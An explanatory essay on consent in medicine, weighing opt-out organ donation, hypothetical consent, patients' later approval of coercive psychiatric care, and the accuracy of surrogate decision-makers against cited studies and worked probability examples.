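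In an invented example, 70 out of 100 people are willing to donate, 30 are not, and nobody ticks the wrong box. Under an opt-in law, 40 of the willing people register and the other 30 never get round to it. Under an opt-out law, 20 of the unwilling people object and the other 10 never get round to it.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Willing, and surgeons take their organs | 40 | 70 |
| Willing, but surgeons leave their organs | 30 | 0 |
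| Unwilling, and surgeons leave their organs | 30 | 20 |
| Unwilling, but surgeons take their organs | 0 | 10 |

The opt-in law leads to 30 cases of wrongly leaving organs, and the opt-out law leads to 10 cases of wrongly taking them. Someone who thinks a wrongful taking is twice as bad should still prefer the opt-out law, because 10 mistakes that count double are equivalent to 20. The opt-in law is better only if a wrongful taking is more than three times as bad.

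But the numbers are uncertain. In the example, 40 people would do nothing under either law, 30 of them willing to donate and 10 unwilling, and which law makes fewer mistakes depends entirely on what those 40 want. Surveys are the obvious way to find out, but Manson warns that it is easy to say you favour donation when saying so commits you to nothing. If 15 of the 30 who seemed willing would really have said no, the opt-in law makes 15 mistakes and the opt-out law makes 25.

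### Whether the two mistakes are equally bad

In *Opt-out and consent* (MacKay 2015), Douglas MacKay argues that opt-out organ donation laws do not respect people's autonomy, because they don't secure actual consent. He rejects both Gill's argument and Ben Saunders's claim that silence can amount to actual consent. But he allows that other considerations, presumably including the lives that transplants save, may outweigh the lack of consent.

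An authority theorist can explain why the two mistakes differ. A woman's right over her body lets her forbid surgeons to take her kidneys, but it doesn't let her require them to. So surgeons who don't take a willing donor's kidneys frustrate her wish without violating her rights, while surgeons who take an unwilling woman's kidneys do violate them.

Zambrano (2021), in *Fewer Mistakes and Presumed Consent*, finds MacKay's objection to Gill unconvincing. He disagrees with Gill because he rejects the principle that governments should choose whichever organ donation policy frustrates the fewest wishes.

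A case about money makes that principle look doubtful. Suppose 70 of a bank's 100 customers would like to give £10 a month to the local hospital, but 30 of those 70 haven't set up the payment. The bank writes to say that it will start taking £10 a month from everyone who doesn't object, and 10 customers who would rather keep their money overlook the letter. The bank has frustrated 10 wishes instead of 30, but the 10 customers can still say that it had no right to take their money. Bioethics Today's *Autonomy by Default* states the general rule that a government or private institution needs individual consent to take resources from some people for the benefit of others, with exceptions such as taxation.

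Gill's best reply is probably that a dead body differs from a bank account because other people have to do something with it. The bank can leave the money where it is, and its customers are alive and can use it. If a woman wanted to donate her organs and other people bury her with them, they have also treated her body in a way she did not choose. She can no longer make decisions, so they can respect her only by doing what she wanted, and when they don't know what that was, they should follow their best guess.

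This is a good reply to anyone who thinks leaving the body alone is always the respectful choice. It is less convincing as a defence of relying on silence, because somebody could have asked the woman during the decades she was alive.

Saunders offers another defence of opt-out laws, which does not depend on what silent people want. He argues that people ought to agree to donate, because donating burdens the dead so little and helps others so much, and that we may therefore treat those who say nothing as if they had agreed. This idea, called *normative consent*, comes from the political philosopher David Estlund. In Estlund's example, a flight attendant tells the uninjured survivors of a plane crash that she can save lives if they do what she says. Estlund thinks a passenger who refuses is still obliged to help, just as if he had agreed.

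Manson replies that this is not consent, because the passenger's agreement makes no difference if he has to help whatever he says. Also, an invalid refusal normally leaves things as they were. If someone forces you to refuse to sign a contract, your refusal is invalid, but you still haven't signed the contract. Saunders would still let people opt out, even wrongly, so he does treat an explicit refusal as decisive. But his argument shows only that a silent woman should have agreed to donate, which gives a surgeon no reason to think that she wanted to or that donating was good for her.

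### How little silence may reveal

A default is whatever happens to people who do nothing, and people tend to stick with it. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, cite an analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. It found that making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, a fairly large effect. In a few of the studies, though, the default made no reliable difference or made people less likely to choose the option.

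In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested how defaults affect organ donation. They asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state, where they would be either donors or non-donors unless they changed their status. The share who ended up as donors was 95 per cent higher when donation was the default, so about half of those who stayed donors would have stayed non-donors if the form had started them there. For these people, doing nothing was weak evidence of what they wanted.

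Some of them may have had no firm wish. Hendrik van Dalen and Kène Henkens gave 2,069 Dutch adults a similar choice and let them answer "I don't know". Consent was 64 per cent higher under the opt-out version when the analysis counted these answers as accepting the default, but the difference fell to 24 per cent when it left them out. Gill divides people into the willing and the unwilling, but a woman who doesn't know whether she wants to donate is neither. Neither policy gets her wishes wrong, but both decide for her whether she will be a donor.

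Alice Moseley and Gerry Stoker offered 4,005 British adults the chance to visit the real organ donor registration site. Consent to visit was 53 per cent higher when the box was already ticked, but fewer than 1 per cent of all participants completed a registration. Agreeing to visit the site was therefore poor evidence that someone would go on to register.

Steffel and colleagues give several reasons why people keep defaults. Changing one takes effort, people with weak preferences put off deciding, and giving up what one already has tends to feel like a loss. People may also take a default as a recommendation. Someone who stays a donor for that reason has made a kind of choice. But like the consent of a patient who agrees because his doctor recommends it, her choice adds little evidence to what the government already believed.

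Silence is better evidence of willingness when people who object usually say so. In the invented example, two-thirds of the unwilling people opt out, leaving 80 silent people, of whom 70 are willing. Silence therefore raises the probability that someone is willing from 0.7 to 0.875. If only 3 of the 30 unwilling people opted out, the probability would rise only to about 0.72. The opt-out law would then lead to 27 mistakes, and the opt-in law would be better if a wrongful taking were even slightly worse than a wrongful omission.

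*Recovery of transplantable organs after cardiac or circulatory death* reports American polls in which about 69 per cent of people were likely to allow donation and about 3 in 10 said they would opt out of a system that presumed their consent. If everyone did as they said, an opt-out law would make very few mistakes. But people who say they will opt out may be no more reliable than people who say they will register. The polls also found that about 57 per cent of people opposed presumed consent, which Gill's argument leaves out. Some people who were willing to donate therefore probably did not want their consent presumed, and an opt-out law would follow their wish to donate but not their wish to make the decision themselves.

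England has had an opt-out law for organ donation since 2020. Some of the NHS staff quoted in *I am in favour of organ donation* worried that Covid had overshadowed the change, and that homeless people, old people and people who were not "tech savvy" would find it hard to record a refusal. One had left the register in protest after many years as a donor, writing, "It is MY gift to give, not theirs." On the register, an objection to the law looks the same as an objection to donating. In *Ethical, Psychological and Social Un/certainties in the Face of Deemed Consent*, an intensive care sister worried about patients who had told people they did not want to donate but had never opted out.

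Surgeons rarely rely on silence alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Donation of Human Organs*, an objection from either the dead person or the family is enough in practice to prevent donation in nearly all countries. A family can correct a mistake if they know what the person wanted, but they may have less evidence of those wishes under an opt-out law. A BMJ blog post notes that a name on the register then shows only that the person never opted out. Steffel and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty may make some families more reluctant to agree.

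This may be one reason why opt-out laws don't always increase donation. Most studies comparing countries have found more donation under such laws, often 15 to 45 per cent more, but wealth, hospitals and attitudes also differ between countries. One study found that donation in Chile fell by 29 per cent in the two years after the law changed in 2010, and that more families refused. It did not adjust for other trends, so the law may not have caused the fall. Even a large rise in donation would not show that the new donors had wanted to donate.

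A government could ask people what they want. Under *mandated choice*, people must answer yes or no before they can, for example, get a driving licence. *An Ethical Defense of a Mandated Choice Consent Procedure* prefers this to an opt-out law, partly because some citizens may not know that an opt-out law exists. If all 100 people in the example answered truthfully and never changed their minds, surgeons would make no mistakes about their wishes. In reality, some would answer carelessly just to get the licence, but they would at least know they had been asked.

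### What asking is worth

An evidence theorist can calculate the value of asking. The earlier surgeon starts with a probability of 0.6 that operating would be good for the patient, and her well-informed patients say yes in 90 per cent of the good cases and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Suppose a good result raises the patient's welfare by 10 units and a bad one lowers it by 20.

If she operates without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If she does nothing, it is 0. If she asks and operates only after a yes, she will do a good operation with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The expected value is then 0.54 × 10 − 0.12 × 20 = 3.

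So asking is worth 3 units more than her best option without it, which is to do nothing. If the question would take ten minutes and cause a little worry, a loss of perhaps half a unit, she should ask. Operating without asking would be a fault even on the evidence view, and even if the operation went well, because she would be risking the patient's welfare when she could easily improve the odds.

The calculation also shows why it matters how she asks. If she explains the procedure so badly that 80 per cent of the patients it would harm still say yes, operating after a yes has an expected value of 0.54 × 10 − 0.32 × 20 = −1. She would do better not to operate, so asking has gained her nothing. A patient's signature may protect her in court even if he doesn't know what he is signing, but it doesn't benefit him.

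Asking is worth less when the surgeon is more confident to begin with.

| Probability that the procedure is good | Operate without asking | Do nothing | Ask, and operate only after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 8.25 |

At a probability of 0.8, she would be right to operate if she could not ask, but asking would still add 2 units of expected value. At 0.95, asking adds nothing, because even a no would only lower the probability to about 0.73, where operating still has an expected value of about 2. She would operate whatever the patient said, so she has no reason to ask for his answer as evidence.

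The surgeon may still want to ask because she values the patient's trust or his wish to decide for himself. She should also doubt her figure of 0.95, because a surgeon who is sure enough not to ask misses answers that might show she is wrong.

Lillehammer's *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case* discusses people whose choices are a poor guide to their interests, such as someone with an addiction or early dementia. Asking for their consent may reveal little about their interests, but it can still help them get along with a carer or practise making decisions. Sometimes asking is more like seeking an opinion. A nurse who says "Do you mind if I make your bed?" may eventually make it whatever the patient says, but she may come back later if the patient says no.

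Asking can also do harm. Lillehammer notes that some people are so anxious about saying no that others can exploit them just by asking, and that insisting on explicit consent can damage a fragile trust. He thinks it is often misguided to insist on consent first when a gentle nudge will do. An evidence theorist can treat all of these as drawbacks of asking and weigh them against its benefits.

### What the authority view adds

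For an authority theorist, the surgeon's reason to ask is as strong at a starting probability of 0.95 as at 0.6, because the decision belongs to the patient either way. If she starts at 0.95 and he refuses, obeying him has an expected loss of about 2 units, but she isn't permitted to avoid that loss by overruling him or by not asking.

For an evidence theorist, operating on a patient who has refused is usually worse than operating on one whom nobody asked, because the refusal is evidence that the operation would harm him. But if the surgeon didn't ask because she was sure the patient would refuse, she had much the same evidence and is about as much at fault. An authority theorist can say that she wrongs both patients, the first by overriding his decision and the second by not letting him make one. The second wrong is easier to avoid, because she only has to ask.

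Lillehammer imagines that his students raid his bookshelf while he is away at a conference. He might have lent them the books if they had asked, but he says that this does not make the raid legitimate. If he would certainly have said yes, an evidence theorist will find little to criticise, because the students would have learned nothing by asking. An authority theorist will still say that the books were his to lend and that the students should have phoned him.

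## What someone would have agreed to, or later approves

Lillehammer's students could have phoned him about the books, but surgeons cannot ask an unconscious emergency patient who will die if they wait for her to wake up. Almost everyone thinks they may operate, and a common explanation is that she would have agreed if awake. This is *hypothetical consent*, the consent someone would give if asked under stated conditions.

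It is hard to explain why it matters what someone would have agreed to. Consent is a power, and a power changes nothing until somebody uses it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, notes that on this reasoning hypothetical consent seems as useless as hypothetical water is to a thirsty person.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about Feinberg) made the classic version of this objection in the 1970s. John Rawls had argued for the principles of justice that people would agree to if none of them knew their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a man would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday, but learned its value on Tuesday, you can't make him sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday. According to Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, contract theorists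 have since used imagined agreements mainly to justify principles, and have avoided asking how we come to be bound by them.

Hypothetical consent may also add nothing to the case for acting. The woman would agree to surgery for some reason, perhaps because she wants to see her children grow up. But then the surgeons can justify the operation by that reason alone, and her hypothetical consent seems merely to follow from it.

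An evidence theorist can accept both objections, because she treats hypothetical consent only as evidence of what is good for the woman. Here it is weak evidence, since the surgeons know nothing about her. They think she would agree because most people are better off alive and know it, which is also why they think surgery is good for her. A friend who had heard her talk about hospitals would give them new evidence.

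### Having the decision and living by one's values

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can be more than evidence of a person's interests. He compares an ordinary unconscious patient with an unconscious Christian Scientist whose religion forbids blood transfusions. Both need blood to live, survival would be equally good for both, and neither has said anything. Yet giving blood to the Christian Scientist seems more troubling, and the natural explanation is that she would have refused.

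That cannot be the whole explanation, because in Enoch's next example an unconscious man would also have refused, out of terror of needles, yet Enoch thinks doctors may give him blood. The man may well wish he did not have this fear, and he would not want to die because of it. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse and also wants to be someone who refuses. She sees her faith as part of who she is, so a transfusion violates something central to her even while she is unconscious.

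Enoch concludes that autonomy involves the same two concerns he separates in his work on adaptive preferences. *Nonalienation* is living by one's own deep values, and *sovereignty* is having the last word. To isolate sovereignty, he imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He understands the risk and insists, though none of his deep values depends on salt. She should still pass it, because the decision is his.

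The table sets out his five patients, all of whom need a transfusion to survive.

| Patient | Would blood override a decision? | Would blood violate deep values? | Enoch's view of giving blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, refuses because of her faith | Yes | Yes | Unsure, but more troubling than for the frightened man |
| Awake, refuses because he fears needles | Yes | No | Unsure |
| Unconscious, would refuse because of her faith | No | Yes | Unsure |
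| Unconscious, would refuse because he fears needles | No | No | Permissible |
| Unconscious, would gladly accept | No | No | Permissible |

Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, because doctors who do what a patient would have wanted may keep her life in line with her values. It cannot serve sovereignty, because if a decision is hers and she has made it, what she would have decided in other circumstances is irrelevant. Enoch therefore thinks that hypothetical consent cannot excuse sex with a person who said no, and that a dictator who governs exactly as his subjects' deepest values require is still a dictator. An unconscious patient has made no decision for the doctors to override, so they mainly need to consider her values.

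Enoch can also explain why hypothetical consent matters. The ordinary patient might have accepted blood out of fear of death, love of life, duty to her family or the wish to finish a philosophy paper, and her doctors do not need to know which. Similarly, a doctor who withholds blood from the Christian Scientist does not need to find any merit in Christian Science. He withholds the blood because she lives by her religion, and he would have the same reason if she were a Jehovah's Witness.

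Enoch tests whether a patient's hypothetical consent matters in addition to her deep values. He imagines an unconscious believer whose values count against a blood transfusion, but who would have lost his nerve and asked for one if he had been awake and facing death. Enoch finds the case unclear, but he is inclined to think it differs both from that of a steadfast believer and from that of someone with no such faith. If it does, values and hypothetical consent both count, though this conclusion is tentative because it rests on an intuition that Enoch does not hold firmly.

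Another problem is that someone who would say yes if asked may still object to your acting without asking. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. So the surgeons need to know whether the unconscious woman would want them to operate without asking her. She almost certainly would, because the alternative is death. But Grace, the sedated patient who was due a flu vaccine, may well prefer the nurse to come back tomorrow.

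### Awake, informed or rational

Suppose Hannah, a Jehovah's Witness, arrives at a hospital unconscious and needs blood to survive. She has left no instructions, but a friend tells the doctors about her faith. Whether they conclude that she would consent depends on which beliefs and values they imagine her having.

If they imagine her as she is, only awake, she refuses. She believes that God forbids transfusions, and she would rather die than disobey.

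They might instead imagine her fully informed. This makes sense for Mill's man at the damaged bridge, who would want someone to stop him if he knew about the rotten planks. But Hannah already knows that blood would save her, and the exact odds would probably not change her mind. Her answer changes only if being fully informed includes knowing whether God forbids transfusions. An atheist doctor will then conclude that she would accept blood, and a Witness doctor will conclude that she would refuse. Neither learns anything about Hannah, because each bases his conclusion on his own religious views.

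Imagining Hannah as fully rational raises a similar problem. If a rational person takes effective means to her own ends, Hannah would still refuse, because she cares more about obeying God than about living longer. But if a rational person responds correctly to the reasons there are, the doctor must decide whether there is good reason to refuse blood before he can say what she would do. Her imagined consent can't guide him, because he has already answered the question without it. Enoch agrees that hypothetical consent is most likely to add nothing under this condition. He also thinks that even if a Christian Scientist would lose her faith if she became rational, giving her blood is still more troubling than giving it to the man who fears needles.

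So the more the doctors' imagined Hannah improves on the real one, the closer they come to asking what would be good for her. Evidence theorists may not mind, since that is what they want to know. Someone who defines welfare by informed desires will even say that Hannah's interests consist in what she would want if she were fully informed. But the doctors should not then claim that Hannah's own will supports the transfusion. If they think her faith is mistaken and that dying for it would be bad for her, it is more honest to say so.

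The philosopher Derek Parfit went further in *On What Matters* (2011). His Consent Principle holds that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. To apply it, we ask whether a person would have enough reason to agree if she knew the relevant facts and could choose how we treat her. In one of Parfit's examples, a rescuer can save either White's life or Grey's leg. Grey might refuse to give up the leg, but Parfit thought that Grey could rationally agree to lose it, because saving White's life is a good enough reason. He thought that White could not rationally agree to die so that Grey could keep a leg.

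Grey's actual answer would make no difference here. The principle comes close to a test of interests when a treatment affects only the patient, but it is not quite one, since losing the leg is bad for Grey. It is also less demanding than asking what a patient *would* choose. She may have enough reason to accept a risky operation and enough reason to decline it. She could then rationally consent to either, and the principle does not settle which the surgeon should do. Parfit also did not mean it to replace asking people. He accepted that some acts are wrong without a person's actual consent, even if she could rationally have given it.

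### What patients think afterwards

If the unconscious woman survives, the surgeons can ask her opinion instead of imagining it. Psychiatrists who admit people to hospital against their will sometimes appeal to patients' later opinions. According to *Coercion in psychiatric care*, many of them believe that patients end up grateful, an idea known as the "thank you" test. The article cites a review of earlier studies in which 33 to 81 per cent of patients later regarded their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial.

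In two larger projects, researchers asked involuntary patients to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Researchers in 11 European countries asked after one month and again after three, and researchers at 22 hospitals in England asked after a year. Both groups counted any rating above 5 as approval.

| | Eligible patients | Interviewed in the first week | Gave a later rating | Thought admission right |
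|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven countries, three months | 4,651 | 2,326 | 1,497 | 63% |
| England, one year | 1,570 | 778 | 396 | 40% |

In the European project, approval rose from 55 per cent at one month to 63 per cent at three. Approval ranged from 46 per cent in Örebro to 86 per cent in Naples, and differences in patients' age, diagnosis and symptoms did not explain the variation. About one patient in nine chose exactly 5 at three months, so not everyone who did not approve thought the admission was wrong.

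The missing patients matter more. In England, nobody knows what three-quarters of the eligible patients thought a year later. The true approval rate could be anywhere from about 10 per cent, if all of them disapproved, to about 85 per cent, if all of them approved. Neither extreme is likely, and the researchers suspected that the true figure was below 40 per cent.

Whether patients later approve also depends on what they are asked, because a patient can think she needed to be in hospital and still have a serious complaint about how she got there. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. Many of the patients in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* likewise accepted later that they had needed inpatient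 care, especially to improve their nutrition, although they viewed it negatively overall. *Coercion in psychiatric care* describes a study by Eriksson and Westrin in which 51 per cent of committed patients said that their care had violated them as a person.

Approval also depends on what patients compare their admission with. When Katsakou and her co-authors interviewed involuntary patients, those who thought their admission was wrong believed less coercive help would have been enough. Ambivalent patients agreed that they had needed urgent treatment and that being in hospital had prevented harm, but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help in the community might have worked.

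Using force may itself make patients less likely to approve of their admission later. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers 1,353 patients in ten European countries, interviewed three months after admission. Of those whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7 per cent approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 per cent of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But staff may have used force mainly on the patients who objected most strongly, who might have disapproved anyway.

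Later approval also doesn't show that a patient benefited, since she may be grateful for a stay that did little for her or resent one that kept her alive. *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) found that patients on average made only limited health and social gains over the following year.

### When treatment produces the approval

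If a clinic gives every patient a drug that makes people glad about whatever has happened to them, all the patients will thank the staff, including those the clinic harmed. Their thanks are equally likely whether or not the clinic served them well (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they are no evidence that it did.

Real hospitals can have a weaker effect of this kind. A patient who is still on the ward may say whatever she thinks will get her out, and 152 of the 1,353 patients in the ten-country study were still in hospital when researchers interviewed them. Patients may also adopt other people's account of what happened. One patient in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients* approved of having been admitted by force, saying, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" This patient may have been right about needing hospital, but the approval adds little evidence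 beyond everyone else's opinion.

When treatment pushes people towards approving of it, their later disapproval is stronger evidence than their approval. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80 per cent of patients whom an admission served well later approve of it, and that 50 per cent of those it served badly also approve, because they trust the staff or want the experience to have had a point. If a psychiatrist initially thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the admission was good for a patient, the patient's approval raises it only to about 0.71, while disapproval lowers it to about 0.38.

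But illness can make people more likely to disapprove. Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge, and none thought their admission had been wholly necessary. They said they had been angry, stressed or even entirely well, rather than psychotic. Perhaps some were right, but some may still have been too ill to judge.

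Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London re-interviewed 94 patients who had lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment when they were admitted. The interviews usually took place about a month after admission, and the researchers tested patients' capacity before asking for their views. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83 per cent) said doctors had made the right decisions for them. Of the 49 others who answered, only 20 (41 per cent) said the same. Detained patients approved about as often as those admitted informally.

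This is better evidence for the "thank you" test than the overall approval rates are, because it comes from people whose decisions doctors would normally have to respect. Still, 35 is a small number, and these patients had improved, so their treatment was more likely to have helped them. The capacity test may also have favoured patients who agreed with their doctors, because it partly measures whether a patient appreciates that what she hears about her illness applies to her. Someone who insists that she was never ill is more likely both to fail the test and to condemn her admission.

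An intervention can change people's values as well as their opinions. Suppose doctors give Hannah blood, her congregation rejects her, and she slowly loses her faith. Five years later she is glad to be alive. Her gladness is good evidence that her new life is going well, and it has weight under a theory that counts desires over a whole life. But it is poor evidence that the transfusion fitted the values she had when she arrived. If unjust pressure had produced her new values, they would also raise the problem of adaptive preferences. And later opinions come only from survivors, since Hannah could not have told the doctors whether they were right if they had let her die.

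### Why approval does not give permission

Now suppose Hannah was awake and competent and refused blood, but the doctors gave it to her anyway, and she later thanks them. On the authority view, they wronged her by overriding her decision. Her thanks may show that the transfusion fits the values she has now, but they don't change who should have made the decision then. She can forgive the doctors or tell them not to apologise, but that would make little sense if they had done nothing to forgive.

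Enoch adds that people's later feelings are a poor guide even to whether an act conflicted with their values. A Christian Scientist might believe that her religion forbids accepting blood but does not make it bad to have received it. She could wake up happy after a transfusion, while the man who fears needles might wake up horrified. Enoch still thinks it was more troubling to give her blood than to give it to him. He also thinks it would be much worse to hide a transfusion from a believer than from a man who merely fears needles, if both would be equally upset by it.

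An evidence theorist will say that a good result does not excuse taking a bad risk with the patient's welfare, because a doctor has to act on what she can know at the time.

Beforehand, she can only forecast approval, and the follow-up studies show how uncertain that forecast is. Fewer than half of the English patients who were still available after a year approved of what had been done. Other fields have even less evidence. Yan, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, reviewed 40 papers and found later gratitude among the main arguments for coercive treatment, but only three of the papers were empirical.

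The surgeons treating the unconscious woman have better grounds for their prediction, since most people want to survive an accident. If they check her bag for a card refusing treatment, find none, and operate, they have acted reasonably even if she wakes up furious because her faith forbade the operation. Operating without checking would needlessly risk violating her deepest values, even if she later thanked them.

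## Estimating the interests of people who once could decide

When the surgeons checked the unconscious woman's bag for a card, they were looking for a decision she had already made. Doctors usually look for such a decision first when a patient can no longer decide. If they find no instructions that settle the matter, someone who knows the patient tries to decide as she would have, which ethicists call *substituted judgement*. If nobody can work out what she would have decided, the doctors do what is best for her. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (Sviri, Nagata and colleagues, 2026) reports that two American medical societies recommend substituted judgement first and best interests second.

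Suppose Arthur, a 78-year-old retired bus driver, has had a severe stroke. He cannot speak and does not seem to understand what people tell him. Now he has pneumonia and will probably die unless he spends a week on a ventilator. If he survives, he will need help with almost everything.

### Advance instructions

Three years ago, Arthur signed a form refusing resuscitation if his heart stopped. English lawyers call this an *advance decision*. It binds his doctors if he was competent when he made it and it covers the treatment and circumstances they now face. To refuse life-sustaining treatment, he had to put his refusal in writing, sign it in front of a witness and state that it applied even if his life was at risk. He could not have used it to demand treatment.

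On the authority view, Arthur's refusal still settles the matter even though he can no longer repeat it. On the evidence view, the form shows what he wanted three years ago, when he was healthy and could only imagine a stroke. People often misjudge how they would feel about living with a disability, so the form is weaker evidence of his interests than it would be if he had lived with one before completing it.

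The form also doesn't cover a ventilator. Arthur might have refused that too, but plenty of people would accept a week on one and still not want their heart restarted. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, note that many people never write instructions and even detailed ones cannot cover every situation. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, say the gap is especially wide in dementia. A refusal of resuscitation does not help a family decide whether to move a confused man out of his house.

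People also change their minds. Sviri and colleagues cite a study that followed outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease for a year, during which more than a third changed their preference about resuscitation or ventilation at least once. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients kept the same preferences but about 30 per cent changed them unpredictably. Arthur's form is therefore probably still right about resuscitation, but his doctors can't be sure. Some wishes also never reach the people who need to know them. In another study that Sviri and colleagues cite, patients' stated wishes about care at the end of life agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time.

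### Deciding as the patient would have decided

Since the form does not settle the matter, the doctors ask Arthur's daughter Jane what he would have wanted. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into the question of what Arthur would decide in these circumstances if he could, and the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. The moral claim relies on hypothetical consent, so it has the same problems, but researchers can test how well people answer the question.

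Researchers describe to a competent patient situations in which he could no longer decide, and ask what he would want. They separately ask his surrogate to predict his answers. Shalowitz et al. reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired responses, and found that surrogates were correct about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors' predictions were less accurate than surrogates'.

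Surprisingly, talking did not help, though results from other studies are mixed. Clayton and colleagues cite a study of 300 pairs in which surrogates predicted better if the patient had discussed end-of-life care with them in detail. Another study, of 2,750 pairs, found no kind of planning that reduced surrogates' errors. In an experiment with 14 pairs, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, but only a third of those who heard a description did. The sample is too small to give more than a hint, but the result suggests that surrogates may sometimes be wrong because they misunderstand the illness rather than the patient.

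The 68 per cent figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many patients wanted treatment. If half of them did, surrogates would be clearly better than a coin toss, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent did, doctors would be right more often by assuming that everyone wanted treatment than by asking surrogates.

### When 96 per cent agreement shows very little

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in an emergency department in Michigan and the relatives or friends who had come with them. None of the patients was there for a stroke. In one hypothetical scenario, the patient had just had a stroke, and the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment.

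| | Patient wants the drug | Patient does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate chooses the drug | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate refuses the drug | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates agreed with the patients in 192 of 200 cases, or 96 per cent. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time.

A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. In both groups, 97.5 per cent chose the drug. If the surrogates had answered without any knowledge of the patients, both members of a pair would still have said yes in 0.975 × 0.975 of cases, and both would have said no in 0.025 × 0.025. That adds up to 95.125 per cent agreement by chance. Kappa takes the agreement above this level and divides it by the most there could have been:

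kappa = (0.96 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) = 0.00875 / 0.04875 ≈ 0.18

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Bryant and colleagues think kappa is misleading here because it tends to be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They prefer another statistic, AC1, which corrects for much less chance agreement in such cases and is 0.96 here. Their objection is reasonable, since these surrogates would seldom have led a doctor to do the wrong thing. But doctors already know that most people want the drug. They ask surrogates in order to identify the few who don't, and these surrogates identified only one of the five.

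The surrogates' refusals were still some evidence of what patients wanted. Five surrogates refused the drug, and one of their patients did not want it. A surrogate's refusal therefore raised the probability that the patient would refuse from 2.5 per cent to 20 per cent, though the second figure is very rough because it depends on five people. A doctor who hears such a refusal has good reason to ask why.

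The same comparison is possible for the study's other three scenarios. One replaced the drug with a procedure to remove the clot. The other two offered a place in a trial of an experimental treatment, either a standard trial or an adaptive one, which assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better.

| Choice | Surrogates who agreed with the patient | Correct if everyone gets the patients' commonest answer |
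|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or clot removal | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or standard trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Drug or adaptive trial | 49% | 58% |

The surrogates never did better than the most common answer (right-hand column), although the comparison is unfair to them because nobody knows the most common answer until the patients have given theirs. The surrogates also had little idea when they were guessing. In the adaptive trial, they were about as accurate as a coin flip but rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

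### Predicting from what other patients want

If the most common answer is right so often, doctors could ask what people like the patient usually want. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this with a simple rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1 per cent chance that he would be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. They took the rule from surveys of the American public and applied it to the scenarios in the earlier studies that gave enough detail. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and the surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Both did better than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier and involved familiar conditions such as coma.

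The rule gave every American the same answer in the same situation. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined method, the *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their treatment preferences and characteristics such as age, religion, education and health, then build a statistical model from the answers. Arthur's doctors would enter his details and get an estimate of how likely he was to want a ventilator.

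The doctors could then combine this estimate with what Jane tells them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of patients like Arthur would refuse the ventilator, but Jane thinks he would accept it. If surrogates in her position are right 70 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct, her answer lowers the probability that he would refuse from 0.9 to about 0.79. This assumes the doctors know only her opinion. If she adds that he watched his brother recover on a ventilator last winter and said he would want the same, they should trust her much more than an average surrogate.

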